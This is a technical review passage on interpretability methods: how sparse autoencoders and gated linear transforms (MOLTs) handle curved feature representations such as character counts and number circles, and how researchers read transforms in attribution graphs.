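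The encoder probably explains the difference. A unit that compares a dot product with a threshold can pick out a narrow arc only if all inputs have about the same length. If it fires within 15 degrees of its direction for inputs of length 1, it fires within 61 degrees for inputs of length 2 and not at all for inputs of length 0.9. Dalili and Mahdavi's first proof avoids this problem by assuming a fixed input length and the best possible activations for every input.

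Michaud and colleagues consider the varying radius more realistic, because features vary in strength. A large dictionary could use most of its units on a few common manifolds and miss rare features. In one of their simulations, a single such manifold took up so many units that an SAE with 100 million units learned only 3 million features. They could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way, but the SAEs they examined for Gemma 2 2B had few units with nearly identical directions.

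### What autoencoders do in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues set out to learn which solution SAEs find in a real language model. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of units $S$ reconstructs all of it:

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\text{ on the manifold.}$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $S$ may contain no more units than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. In tiling, different units cover different regions of the manifold instead. Shattering is tiling in which the units divide the manifold into nearly separate pieces and rarely fire together. Dilution is tiling in which many overlapping units fire at each point and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

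They first trained SAEs on artificial sums of a few known manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices. SAEs that allowed very few active units shattered the manifolds, and those that allowed many diluted them. SAEs with an intermediate number, about four, came closest to capturing them.

For the main experiment, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active units. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each manifold, they picked units one at a time, each time taking the one that explained most of the remaining variance. Accuracy kept improving as they added units well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold spans, so the SAEs had not captured it. The SAEs had not fully shattered it either, because neighbouring units overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues therefore place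 them between capture and shattering, in the dilution regime.

The criterion for capture is strict, because even an ideal SAE with non-negative activations needs three directions to reach every point of a circle around zero, one more than the definition allows. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the improvement continued well beyond the manifold's dimension. A better objection is that some of the pieces are meaningful. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some units that fired for years with a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. Written years consist of digits, so this division may reflect how the model processes the number.

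Researchers can sometimes regroup the units that represent parts of the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting a statistical model of which units tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. The resulting groups recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing decoder vectors worked poorly, since two units on the same circle can point in perpendicular or opposite directions. The researchers regard such grouping as a workaround, because units that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

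### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed example of a model using a curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025). The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the main MOLT experiment, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Tokens don't include character counts, so the model has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

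The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions account for 95 percent of the variance among these averages. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions. A linear regression also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher who saw only that result could have mistaken the curve for a single direction.

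A curve has two advantages over a straight line for representing counts. Its points can be well separated and similar in length, whereas a line would need vectors of very different lengths to keep 150 neighbouring counts distinguishable. A matrix can also rotate a curve, but it can only stretch, shrink or flip the positions on a line through zero.

Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse dictionary with 10 million features, ten of which tile this curve. For example, one fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time. The ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near their decoder vectors.

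The model uses the curve in three steps:

1. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the line width. Their matrices twist one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the head attends to the previous line break when the end of the line is near.
2. Several heads with different offsets combine to give the number of characters left. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters.
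3. Late in the model, the characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace greatly affected the prediction loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within that subspace changed where the model broke the line. However, attention heads do the twisting, so the study doesn't show that MLP layers perform similar operations.

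Open models have similar features. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE features that each peak at a particular position in the line, and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting. The helix is only an approximation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix fitted one model's character counts with an $R^2$ of 0.69 between 20 and 150 characters, but only 0.18 when the range extended to 300.

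### Units that are small subspaces

One remedy is to make each unit a small subspace and apply the sparsity limit to whole units. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such models block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). They reconstruct a vector as

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in K(x)}D_g\,z_g(x),$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, $z_g(x)$ contains $b$ coordinates, and $K(x)$ is the set of active blocks. The coordinates can be negative, so a block with $b=2$ can cover a whole circle. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates indicate where on the manifold the input lies. Since an active block counts once wherever the input lies, tiling the circle no longer saves anything.

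Fel and colleagues tested three versions. The "vanilla" version learns the encoder and decoder separately and keeps the blocks with the longest $z_g$. The "Grassmannian" version selects blocks the same way, but makes each block's directions perpendicular and reuses them as the encoder. The "group lasso" version shortens every $z_g$ and switches off the blocks whose $z_g$ reaches zero.

In tests on artificial sums of known manifolds, a single block explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance of its matching manifold, close to the ceiling of 99 percent. An ordinary SAE explained about 53 percent, even though it could use as many units as the manifold had dimensions.

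Like merged rank-one units, blocks save bits on indices. Choosing 8 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks takes about 81 bits, while choosing 24 of 12,288 separate directions takes about 247. On DINOv3, a vision model, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest total descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block effectively used only about three.

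In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers had already found a family of neurons that each detect curves at certain orientations. SAEs had found more curve detectors, each for a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered all orientations. The block also contained a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated 180 degrees.

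Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language less well than images. The best evidence on language comes from Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder (SASA). It also keeps the groups with the largest coordinates, and it adds a penalty on the singular values of each group's matrix, so that a group can shrink to fewer dimensions. On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active, with three kinds of single-direction SAE that had as many decoder vectors and active coordinates:

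| Measure | SASA | Best single-direction SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families include weekdays, months and colours. The absorption score for families favours SASA because it counts a whole group of six directions for SASA but only one direction for an SAE. The prediction test is fairer because each method can use up to six directions. Both methods lose little accuracy, but SASA's loss of 1.3 percent is more than four times the SAE's 0.3 percent.

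In Mistral-7B, one SASA group contains the full ring of months. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed a group's subspace from prompts that called for a month, the probability of a month name fell from 86 to 41 percent, while removing a random subspace had no effect. The remaining 41 percent suggests the model also represents months elsewhere.

Training doesn't always put a whole manifold in one block, even when the block could hold it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the artificial test with a fixed block size and found a recovery of 0.77 for BSFs and 0.36 for SAEs. Even with exactly as many blocks as features, some manifolds split between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops blocks with overlapping directions from being active together, and raised the share of well-recovered manifolds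 from 0.77 to 0.90. Giving blocks different sizes failed because features settled early into blocks of the wrong size and stayed there.

Initialisation therefore seems to matter, and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) provides some support for this. Chang and Krutsylo used labelled objects in images both to initialise the blocks and to guide training. A language model judged that 93 percent of sampled pairs of a block's strongest responses shared a specific meaning, compared with 68 percent for blocks trained with the same labels but without the special initialisation or adaptive loss weights. Because this approach needs labels, it isn't enough on its own to find concepts that nobody has thought of.

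### How a subspace unit differs from a transform

An active SASA group contributes $D_gE_gx$, where $E_g$ is its part of the encoder. This has the same form as the matrix part of a MOLT transform, $U_tV_tx$. But the group has to reproduce part of its input, so its matrix should act roughly like the identity within its subspace. A transform predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can rotate the subspace or map it to a different one. For the days of the week, a group would map Tuesday to Tuesday, while a transform could map Tuesday to Thursday.

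Their gates also differ. A group becomes active when the input has a large component in the group's own subspace. A transform's gate depends on a separate direction $e_t$, so one transform could act on the weekday circle when the text requires the day after tomorrow, and another when it requires yesterday. A block model therefore can't show what an MLP layer does to a circle, though it could supply the description of inputs and outputs that Lindsey and colleagues want to use alongside MOLT.

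### Whether tiling is a fault

Gurnee and colleagues take a more favourable view of tiling. They argue that the ten count features and the curve can both be valid descriptions of the same object, with the features giving approximate local coordinates on the curve. But the feature description is more complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". If ten features tile the count and another ten tile the line width, explaining a head that compares them requires accounting for 100 interactions, while the geometric account needs only a twist with an offset.

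The features also helped the researchers find the curve. Their first attempts, with only probes and interventions, made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features split further by line width. This is evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries keep cutting a manifold into finer pieces.

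But the evidence for stable tiling comes from one curve in one model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tiling is stable because the count has a natural starting point at the beginning of the line. A circle has no such point, so different SAEs could divide it at different places. Even when tiling describes a representation accurately, single tiles can be the wrong units for changing it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that strengthening one tile pushes the activation off the curve, which may be why steering with single features often works poorly.

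## Whether gated linear maps keep geometric computations whole

Addition, the example that motivated MOLT, is a natural test of whether gated matrices keep whole a computation that single directions break up. Researchers have studied in detail how language models add, but they disagree about how much geometry is involved.

### Lookup features in transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Some features in their cross-layer transcoder detect a property of one of the numbers being added, such as ending in 6. These activate lookup features, which respond to combinations of the two numbers. One lookup feature fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum, and this estimate combined with the last digit gives 95.

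Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the units for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the units for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

The lookup features follow partly from the form of a transcoder. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is a sum of one term for each operand and a constant, $f(a,b)=p(a)+q(b)+c$. It follows that

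$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

If a unit fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no single unit can detect that two separately represented numbers add up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and it makes the lookup features necessary as an intermediate step.

The constraint also applies to ordinary ReLU neurons, but not to neurons that multiply two readings of the input. For example, if even operands are encoded as +1 and odd operands as −1, the product of the two encoded values is +1 exactly when the sum of the operands is even. In a model with gated MLP layers, lookup features could therefore reflect a limitation of the transcoder that the original layer doesn't share.

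### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the vector for a number $a$ is approximately

$$C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\top},$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T_1,\dots,T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period gives a circle (for period 2, just two points), and the first term adds a straight line, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point.

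To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced that number's vector. Inserting the true vector for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, the nine main directions of variation by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix did worse than the nine directions on division, multiplication and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

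Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which works like turning the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert it into the answer. The evidence for the helices before and after this step is good, but the step itself remains unexplained. They suspect that the layers use identities such as

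$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b,$$

but could not isolate this computation. Small transformers can also learn a different method, known as the "Pizza" algorithm, so a circular answer doesn't reveal how a layer produced it.

Periodic patterns alone are weaker evidence than this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that many kinds of language model have these patterns in their number representations, but that only some have representations that let a linear classifier separate numbers by remainder. This depends on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser.

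### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the missing step. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which it places the months.

Several results support this. At the last token, the researchers could not reliably find the circle of months until layers 22 to 25, although the model had combined the two inputs by layer 18. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an addition prompt, the model tended to output the ordinary sum, sometimes with an extra 100. This worked even for many questions that the model had answered wrongly. In 63 percent of those interventions, the model had computed the right sum but failed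 to turn it into the right month.

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace that carries the answer. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86 percent. (Transcoders for this layer have similar units, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that removing them does nearly as much damage.)

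Each neuron's activity repeats as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the plane of the circle with the same period. Neurons produce the answer together. For period 5, six neurons each write along their own direction, and their combined output points roughly to the sum modulo 5. A lookup table would need 25 entries, one for each pair of remainders.

Llama's MLP layers are gated, so each neuron multiplies two projections of the input, the gate and a second projection. On the task about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one operand through the gate and mainly the other through the second projection, which gives the kind of product that the trigonometric identity requires. On plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix the operands in both projections, and nobody has shown that their products add up to the identity.

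The causal evidence is weaker for the circles than for the neurons. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answer by moving its activations around them, and the method failed on some prompts. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the work, calls the circles "real computational objects" but acknowledges in a note that the enlargement leaves the explanation incomplete. Later layers may also read something other than the circles.

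### Addition as a set of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account that doesn't rely on geometry. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely. They studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to do arithmetic accurately. One of these neurons fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely.

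They were able to sort 91 percent of the important neurons by type of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies in this range". Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several applicable rules at once did more damage. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for the problems their labels describe. But the researchers chose the types by hand, and a neuron could belong to a type if just over 60 percent of the relevant problems matched.

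The two accounts overlap a great deal. For example, a neuron that fires when the answer ends in 5 follows a heuristic, and its activity is also periodic, with period 10. The accounts differ on whether the neurons' outputs separately promote particular answers or add up to a point on a circle that later layers use. The results for Llama's layer 18 favour the circle. The heuristics account fits neurons for broad ranges better, and Ameisen and colleagues also found important units that periodic functions don't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

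If addition is mostly a collection of separate votes, there may be little geometry for a MOLT's matrices to preserve.

### A worked example: rotations and lookup tables

If numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding a fixed number is a rotation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) fitted a single matrix for "+1" to a model's number representations, using only addition problems in text. The matrix preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. In 67 percent of cases, it mapped a number's representation closer to that of the correct successor than to that of any other number. It did about as well on subtraction and on problems in images. The paper treats this as a regularity of the representation, not as evidence that the model adds this way.

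Adding a variable number is harder, because the angle of rotation depends on the second operand. An invented example, which comes from none of the papers, shows what a MOLT and a transcoder could each do. Suppose that a layer receives two digits $a$ and $b$ on separate circles, with 36 degrees for each digit:

$$c(n)=(\cos 36n^\circ,\ \sin 36n^\circ).$$

The input is $x=(c(a),c(b))$, and the layer outputs $c(a+b)$. A MOLT can reproduce this with ten transforms, one for each value of $b$:

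$$f(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{9}\text{ReLU}\big(10\,(c(t)\cdot c(b)-0.9)\big)\,R_t\,c(a),$$

where $R_t$ rotates by $36t$ degrees. If $a=4$ and $b=3$, the gate for $t=3$ is $10(1-0.9)=1$. The neighbouring gates are off because $\cos 36^\circ=0.81$ is below the threshold of 0.9. The active transform rotates $a$'s point from 144 to 252 degrees, which is the point for 7. Each transform has rank two and $5d$ parameters, so the ten have $50d$.

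A transcoder with one active unit per input needs a unit for every pair of digits. The unit for $(i,j)$ has the activation

$$\text{ReLU}\big(10\,(c(i)\cdot c(a)+c(j)\cdot c(b)-1.9)\big)$$

and writes $c(i+j)$. The 100 units have $200d$ parameters. Without an output bias, no smaller set can be exact with only one active unit per input. Two pairs with the same sum cannot share a unit, since the parallelogram constraint would make it fire on a pair with a different sum.

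Both surrogates are exact on all 100 inputs and have an L0 of 1, but their derivatives differ. The transform's Jacobian with respect to $c(a)$ is the full rotation $R_b$, while the lookup feature's is $10\,c(a+b)\,c(a)^\top$, which has rank one. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, but the lookup feature responds only to changes along the radius, which alter the length of $a$'s vector. A small step around the circle, towards a different digit, has no first-order effect on its output.

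The two surrogates have the same Jacobian with respect to $c(b)$, $10\,c(a+b)\,c(b)^\top$. The MOLT keeps $a$'s circle whole but splits $b$'s circle into ten pieces, because each gate is active for only one value of $b$. A learned rotation, which Barez and colleagues suggest for modular addition, therefore keeps only $a$'s circle whole.

To keep both circles whole, a surrogate has to multiply the operands. A MOLT can do this because its gate multiplies its matrix. Writing $\beta=36b^\circ$ and $Q$ for a rotation by 90 degrees,

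$$c(a+b)=\cos\beta\;c(a)+\sin\beta\;Q\,c(a).$$

ReLU gates can't be negative, so each term needs two transforms, one for positive values and one for negative. The four transforms have only $20d$ parameters and are exact for every angle, including those between digits.

The restriction to one active unit also exaggerates the transcoder's weakness. For each value $t$ of $b$, let three unit vectors $u_1,u_2,u_3$ point 120 degrees apart in $a$'s plane. Three transcoder units with activations

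$$\text{ReLU}\big(u_i\cdot c(a)+12\,(c(t)\cdot c(b)-0.9)\big)$$

and decoder vectors $\tfrac23R_tu_i$ then reproduce the rotation exactly. This transcoder has 30 units and $60d$ parameters, not many more than the ten rotations.

| Surrogate | Units | Parameters | L0 | L1 penalty | Follows small steps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, lookup table | 100 | $200d$ | 1 | 1.00 | neither circle |
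| Transcoder, three units per value of $b$ | 30 | $60d$ | 3 | 2.40 | $a$'s circle |
| MOLT, lookup table of rank-one transforms | 100 | $300d$ | 1 | 0.71 | neither circle |
| MOLT, ten rotations | 10 | $50d$ | 1 | 1.41 | $a$'s circle |
| MOLT, product | 4 | $20d$ | 1.8 | 1.79 | both circles |

The L1 penalty is the average over the 100 inputs, scaled by decoder length or Frobenius norm as in training. The lookup table has the lowest penalty for both kinds of surrogate. In the MOLT's lookup table, each transform only maps one input to one output, which takes a smaller matrix than rotating the whole plane. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor MOLTs that keep the circles whole. Limiting the number of transforms might, because a MOLT that has to cover everything a layer does would not have enough transforms to use 100 for adding digits.

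Jacobian similarity can also mislead. If the original layer computes the product above, its Jacobian with respect to both operands has a similarity of 0.71 with the lookup transcoder's, but only 0.59 with that of the ten rotations. The rotations handle one operand perfectly and the lookup table handles neither, but the steep gates dominate the comparison.

### What trained surrogates have shown

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that researchers could use compositions of transforms to understand compositional structure in a model's representations, but say they have not yet shown this. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a trained MOLT keeps arithmetic, or any other computation on a manifold, whole.

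*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) contains the closest test of a sparse surrogate. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that can represent several layers with one set of units. The paper trained crosscoders on a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, with a penalty that pushed each neuron to depend mainly on a single feature. Reconstruction error rose sharply once one feature accounted for more than about 60 percent of a neuron's total, probably because each neuron in this network carries at least a sine and a cosine, and the network needs both. This supports the complaint about single directions, but the experiment did not test a surrogate built from matrices.

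There is also evidence that multiplication helps networks learn such operations. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on tasks including arithmetic modulo 97 and three-dimensional rotations. They report that layers that multiply two linear functions of the input recovered the true operations, while layers with ordinary activation functions did not. For modular addition, their benchmark was an ideal table of outputs that uses all frequencies equally, so a network that adds correctly using only a few frequencies would look wrong by this measure. Their networks also learned the tasks directly, whereas a MOLT has to copy a layer that may compute the same function differently.

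A decisive experiment could start with the small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, its MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons, and its answers depend almost entirely on that layer's output. Researchers could train MOLTs and transcoders to copy the layer on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and test them on the rest. A pure lookup table has no unit for a pair missing from its training data. In the invented example, by contrast, two values of $a$ determine each of the ten rotations, so 20 of the 100 pairs would be enough to fit them all.

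The researchers could then move one operand to positions between whole numbers and check whether the surrogate's output follows the original layer's. They would have to test each operand separately, since a MOLT could keep one circle whole and break up the other. They should also compare the MOLT with transcoders that have more active units, because it would too easily outperform a transcoder limited to one or two.

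A positive result in this network would show that MOLT training can find a geometric solution when the surrogate has nothing else to learn. A harder test would use layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers already know which neurons perform addition and which planes they write to. After training a MOLT on that layer with ordinary text, they could check whether it computes the sum for all pairs of digits with a few transforms or still uses different transforms for different pairs.

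## Reading what a transform does

A MOLT is useful for interpretability only if researchers can explain which inputs open each transform's gate and what its matrix does to them. So far, the gates have been fairly easy to interpret, but the matrices have been much harder.

### What opens a gate

Lindsey and colleagues interpret gates the way researchers interpret SAE and transcoder units, by looking for a common property in the passages of text on which a transform is active. In early layers they found transforms that respond to particular tokens, and in middle and later layers they found transforms that respond to more abstract properties of the context. Even the high-rank transforms, which are active more often, were fairly easy to label. For example, one was active on full stops and another on text in Spanish.

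These are impressions from looking at examples. Oldfield and colleagues measured how well single MxD experts worked in probing and steering, but there appear to be no such figures for MOLT. A label for the gate also reveals little about what the matrix does. "Spanish text" covers grammar, spelling, names and facts, and a matrix of rank 512 can do something different for each.

### Scores for pairs of features

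To find out what the matrices do, Lindsey and colleagues first trained one SAE on the residual stream just before the MOLT layer and another just after it. They then scored how strongly each transform connects a source feature $s$ in the first SAE to a target feature $j$ in the second:

$$e_j^\top\,U_tV_t\,d_s.$$

The transform's matrix acts on the source's decoder vector $d_s$, and the dot product with the target's encoder vector $e_j$ gives the effect on the target. (Lindsey and colleagues call $d_s$ an encoder vector, which looks like a slip.)

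Suppose a transform maps countries to their capitals. Its matrix is the rotation from the earlier example, which sends $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ to $(-x_2,x_1,0)$. "France" has the decoder vector $(1,0,0)$ and "Japan" has $(0,1,0)$. After the layer, "Paris" has the encoder vector $(0,1,0)$ and "Tokyo" has $(-1,0,0)$. The first SAE also has a "violin" feature with the decoder vector $(0.8,0.6,0)$, which overlaps with both country vectors because the space is too small to keep all features apart.

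| Source feature | Score with "Paris" | Score with "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 |
| Violin | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The scores for the two countries are high, as hoped. The scores for "violin" are almost as high, although violins have nothing to do with either city. If the gate opens only on questions about capitals, and those questions never mention violins, the two violin scores never affect the surrogate's output, but a researcher can't tell this from the table alone.

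Lindsey and colleagues found their real scores difficult to interpret and presumed this was the reason. Their list would also have been very long, because 10,000 features in each SAE and 1,000 transforms give 100 billion scores.

### Interference weights

The "violin" scores are examples of interference weights, connections that exist only because features share a limited space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) shows how these weights arise in small artificial networks. When features are in superposition on both sides of a weight matrix, the connections between them are in superposition too. In one of the paper's networks, which represents 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlap in size, so discarding small weights doesn't separate the two kinds.

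Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder units and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse.

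A weight's effect on the model's output probabilities on real text was a better guide than its size. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats. But this left roughly 100 million weights, and in a random sample of all the weights, 47.6 percent were at least slightly helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering alone won't produce a model that people can read, and that researchers need a better set of units.

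The same idea could make scores for transforms more useful. One could multiply each score by the product of the gate's value and the source feature's activation, averaged over a large body of text. In the example, the score for "violin" would then be close to zero, because that feature is rarely active when the gate is open. This would remove connections that never operate but keep interference between features that do appear together.

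### Transforms on the edges of a graph

Lindsey and colleagues had more success examining transforms one prompt at a time, using attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues developed for transcoders. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the surrogate's errors. An edge shows how much one node contributes to another. One prompt asks Anthropic's 18-layer model for the acronym of an invented organisation, the "Digital Analytics Group". In its graph, paths run from features for each word, through features that promote that word's first letter, to the output "DAG".

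A transform of rank two or more can't be a node in such a graph because it has no fixed output direction, so Lindsey and colleagues use SAE features as nodes and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. A rank-one transform could be a node, as could a gated linear neuron. Ameisen and colleagues note that the model's own neurons could also be nodes.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a closely related procedure for attention heads. With transforms in place of heads, it would work as follows:

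1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, and a MOLT for each MLP layer of interest.
2. Run the model on a prompt, and record which features and transforms are active and how strongly.
3. For each pair of active features in adjacent layers, split the edge into a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP layer, and a part that the residual stream carries unchanged.
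4. Split the MLP part by transform. The share of transform $t$ is

$$f_s(x)\,f_j(x)\,g_t(x)\;d_j^\top U_tV_t\,d_s.$$

5. Label the edge with the transforms that have the largest shares, and remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

Here $f_s$ and $f_j$ are the two features' activations and $g_t$ is the gate's value. The formula uses the target's decoder vector where the earlier score used its encoder vector, because Kamath and colleagues treat SAE encoders only as a tool for finding which features are active. The share is zero if either feature or the transform is inactive, so on a question about France's capital, "violin" has a share of zero however high its score.

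Labels are most informative when the same features feed into different outcomes. Kamath and colleagues found such a case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, in another version, whether it is red. In both versions, the important edges start from fairly generic features on the word "banana". These features don't explain why one answer is "yes" and the other "no", but the heads that carry the edges do. One set of heads carries the edge when the colour fits the fruit, and another set when it doesn't. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "yes" to "no". If an MLP layer applies different operations to the same features, transforms could show this in the same way.

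The labels could also link prompts to each other. In a joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. If the same transform connected France to Paris on one prompt and Japan to Tokyo on another, that would be evidence of a general operation. If an SAE has split a circle of weekdays into seven features, a "two days later" transform would appear as seven edges with the same label.

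Labels also add clutter to graphs that are already crowded. Even after pruning, a transcoder graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and several transforms can contribute to each edge. Lindsey and colleagues call the resulting graphs "somewhat more unwieldy".

### Useful and redundant transforms

Lindsey and colleagues report that some transforms performed interpretable computations while others had unclear roles, and they describe the overall evidence as "signs of life". Many edges passed through transforms that respond to key words such as "is" or "Assistant", which often come just before an answer, when the model may need many kinds of information at once. Such a transform may therefore do several unrelated jobs, and its label would identify only where in the text it does them.

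Another transform responded to France and mapped a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. This adds nothing to an edge that already connects France to Paris. If the gate opens only when "France" is active, and the matrix acts only on that feature, the matrix always maps the same input direction to the same output direction. A single transcoder unit could do that. The transform would be an entry in a lookup table, which Lindsey and colleagues designed MOLTs to avoid. MOLT's L1 penalty may encourage such lookup-table entries, since in the invented addition example the penalty was lowest for the lookup table.

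Researchers could test for redundancy by counting how many different source features a transform maps across a large set of prompts and checking whether it maps them in related ways. A "capital" transform should map many countries, each to its own capital, while the "France" transform might map only France. The "France" transform could still be useful if it also maps "language" to "French" and "currency" to "euro", because the gate would then supply the country and the matrix the relation. The edge from France to Paris is not enough to tell these cases apart.

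### Why the gate opened

The shares above treat the gates' values as given, which keeps the contributions additive but leaves out the features that opened the gates. Transcoder graphs have a similar gap because they hold attention patterns fixed. In one prompt that Kamath and colleagues discuss, Haiku has to repeat an aunt's name, Sally. The original graph showed a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another.

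The capital transform shows that fixing the gate can hide a feature's entire effect. Let the gate be $\text{ReLU}(0.15x_1+1.2x_3-1)$, and let the feature "capital", which represents "the question asks for a capital", have the decoder vector $(0,0,1)$. If "France" has activation 2 and "capital" has activation 1, the input is $(2,0,1)$, the gate's value is 0.5, and the transform adds 1 to the input of "Paris". With the gate fixed, all of this contribution comes from "France", and "capital" gets no edge because the matrix sends its decoder vector to zero. But removing "capital" closes the gate and reduces the contribution from 1 to 0.

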